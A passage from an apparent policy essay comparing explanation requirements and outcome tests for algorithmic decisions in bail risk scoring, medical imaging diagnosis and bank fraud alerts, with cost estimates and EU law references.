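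The known loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is small. The short rule list in Rudin's example had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, and a court system can build and run such a list cheaply. These results come from a few datasets, so a better opaque model may exist. But the government can test for that before it adopts a model, and a defendant can't. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the government, as Garrett and Rudin do.

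Outcome tests are less informative for bail than they appear, because a court can observe new offences only among the defendants it releases. If it detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, nobody learns how many of the 300 would have committed no new offence. If the model overrates the risk of one group and judges detain most of its members, the records will contain few of the cases that would expose the error. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse. Courts should still run these tests, but the tests cannot replace a model that the defence can read.

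### A medical image

A missed tumour can be fatal, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary surgery. A patient can ask another doctor to look at the same image without having to understand the model, but cannot usefully contest the weight the model gave a pixel.

A readable model that works directly on pixels would probably be much less accurate, and its errors would harm patients. Exact attributions are feasible only if software first divides the image into regions. With 20 regions and one reference image, the model has to run on about a million combinations, which takes 17 minutes at 1,000 images a second. Sampling takes two minutes at the same speed. The earlier bound requires 6,635 sampled orders of the regions, or about 126,000 model runs, to estimate every region's contribution to a predicted probability within 0.05, with a 1% chance of failure.

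The computation is therefore possible, but a certified map would still not show whether the diagnosis was right. Maps for faulty and sound models can look alike, and the evidence that explanations help doctors is mixed. Regulators have no strong reason to require certified maps, although a hospital that wants to use them could first test whether they help its doctors.

Outcome tests are much more useful because biopsies and later examinations often reveal the correct diagnosis. They have to cover the hospital's own scanners and patients. If the model detects 90% of 400 confirmed cancers, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For a group of 40 of those patients, it is about 9 points, which is too wide to rule out a serious weakness, so hospitals would need to pool their results. The tests should also include follow-up of patients whom the model cleared, since a missed cancer may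 not appear for years. Outcome tests measure the harm that patients care about, but they cost far more than computing an attribution.

EU law does not give these patients the same right to an explanation as loan applicants. Article 86 of the AI Act covers the uses listed in Annex III, but AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act.

### A fraud alert

Most fraud alerts do limited harm if the bank resolves them quickly. They are also often wrong. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of the fraud while flagging 0.5% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it raises 800 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so 86% of the alerts affect honest customers.

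Such a customer needs a fast way to confirm the payment. A list of attributions would not release the money any sooner, and it could help a thief learn which signals to avoid. Confirmations also let the bank measure its false alarm rate directly and compare it across groups of customers. A regulator could set a time limit for the review and require the bank to report these rates. The regulator would not need to restrict the choice of model, which matters when a small loss of accuracy affects millions of payments.

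The bank's analysts may still use fast attributions to sort their queue, since they can look at the transaction itself before deciding.

The case for exact attribution is stronger if the bank closes the customer's account, because the customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and other banks may refuse to open an account. No payment is waiting by then, so the bank has time to compute exact values or, for a very large model, a certified approximation. This requires the bank to have kept the inputs and the version of the model that raised the alert. With 100 inputs of eight bytes each, the records for all the alerts from ten million payments take up less than 50 megabytes, plus the space for the model and its reference cases. A regulator could require this storage for every alert and the computation only for account closures. If revealing the reasons to the customer would help criminals,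 the bank could give its reasons to an authority or a court instead, as the Court of Justice requires for disputed trade secrets.
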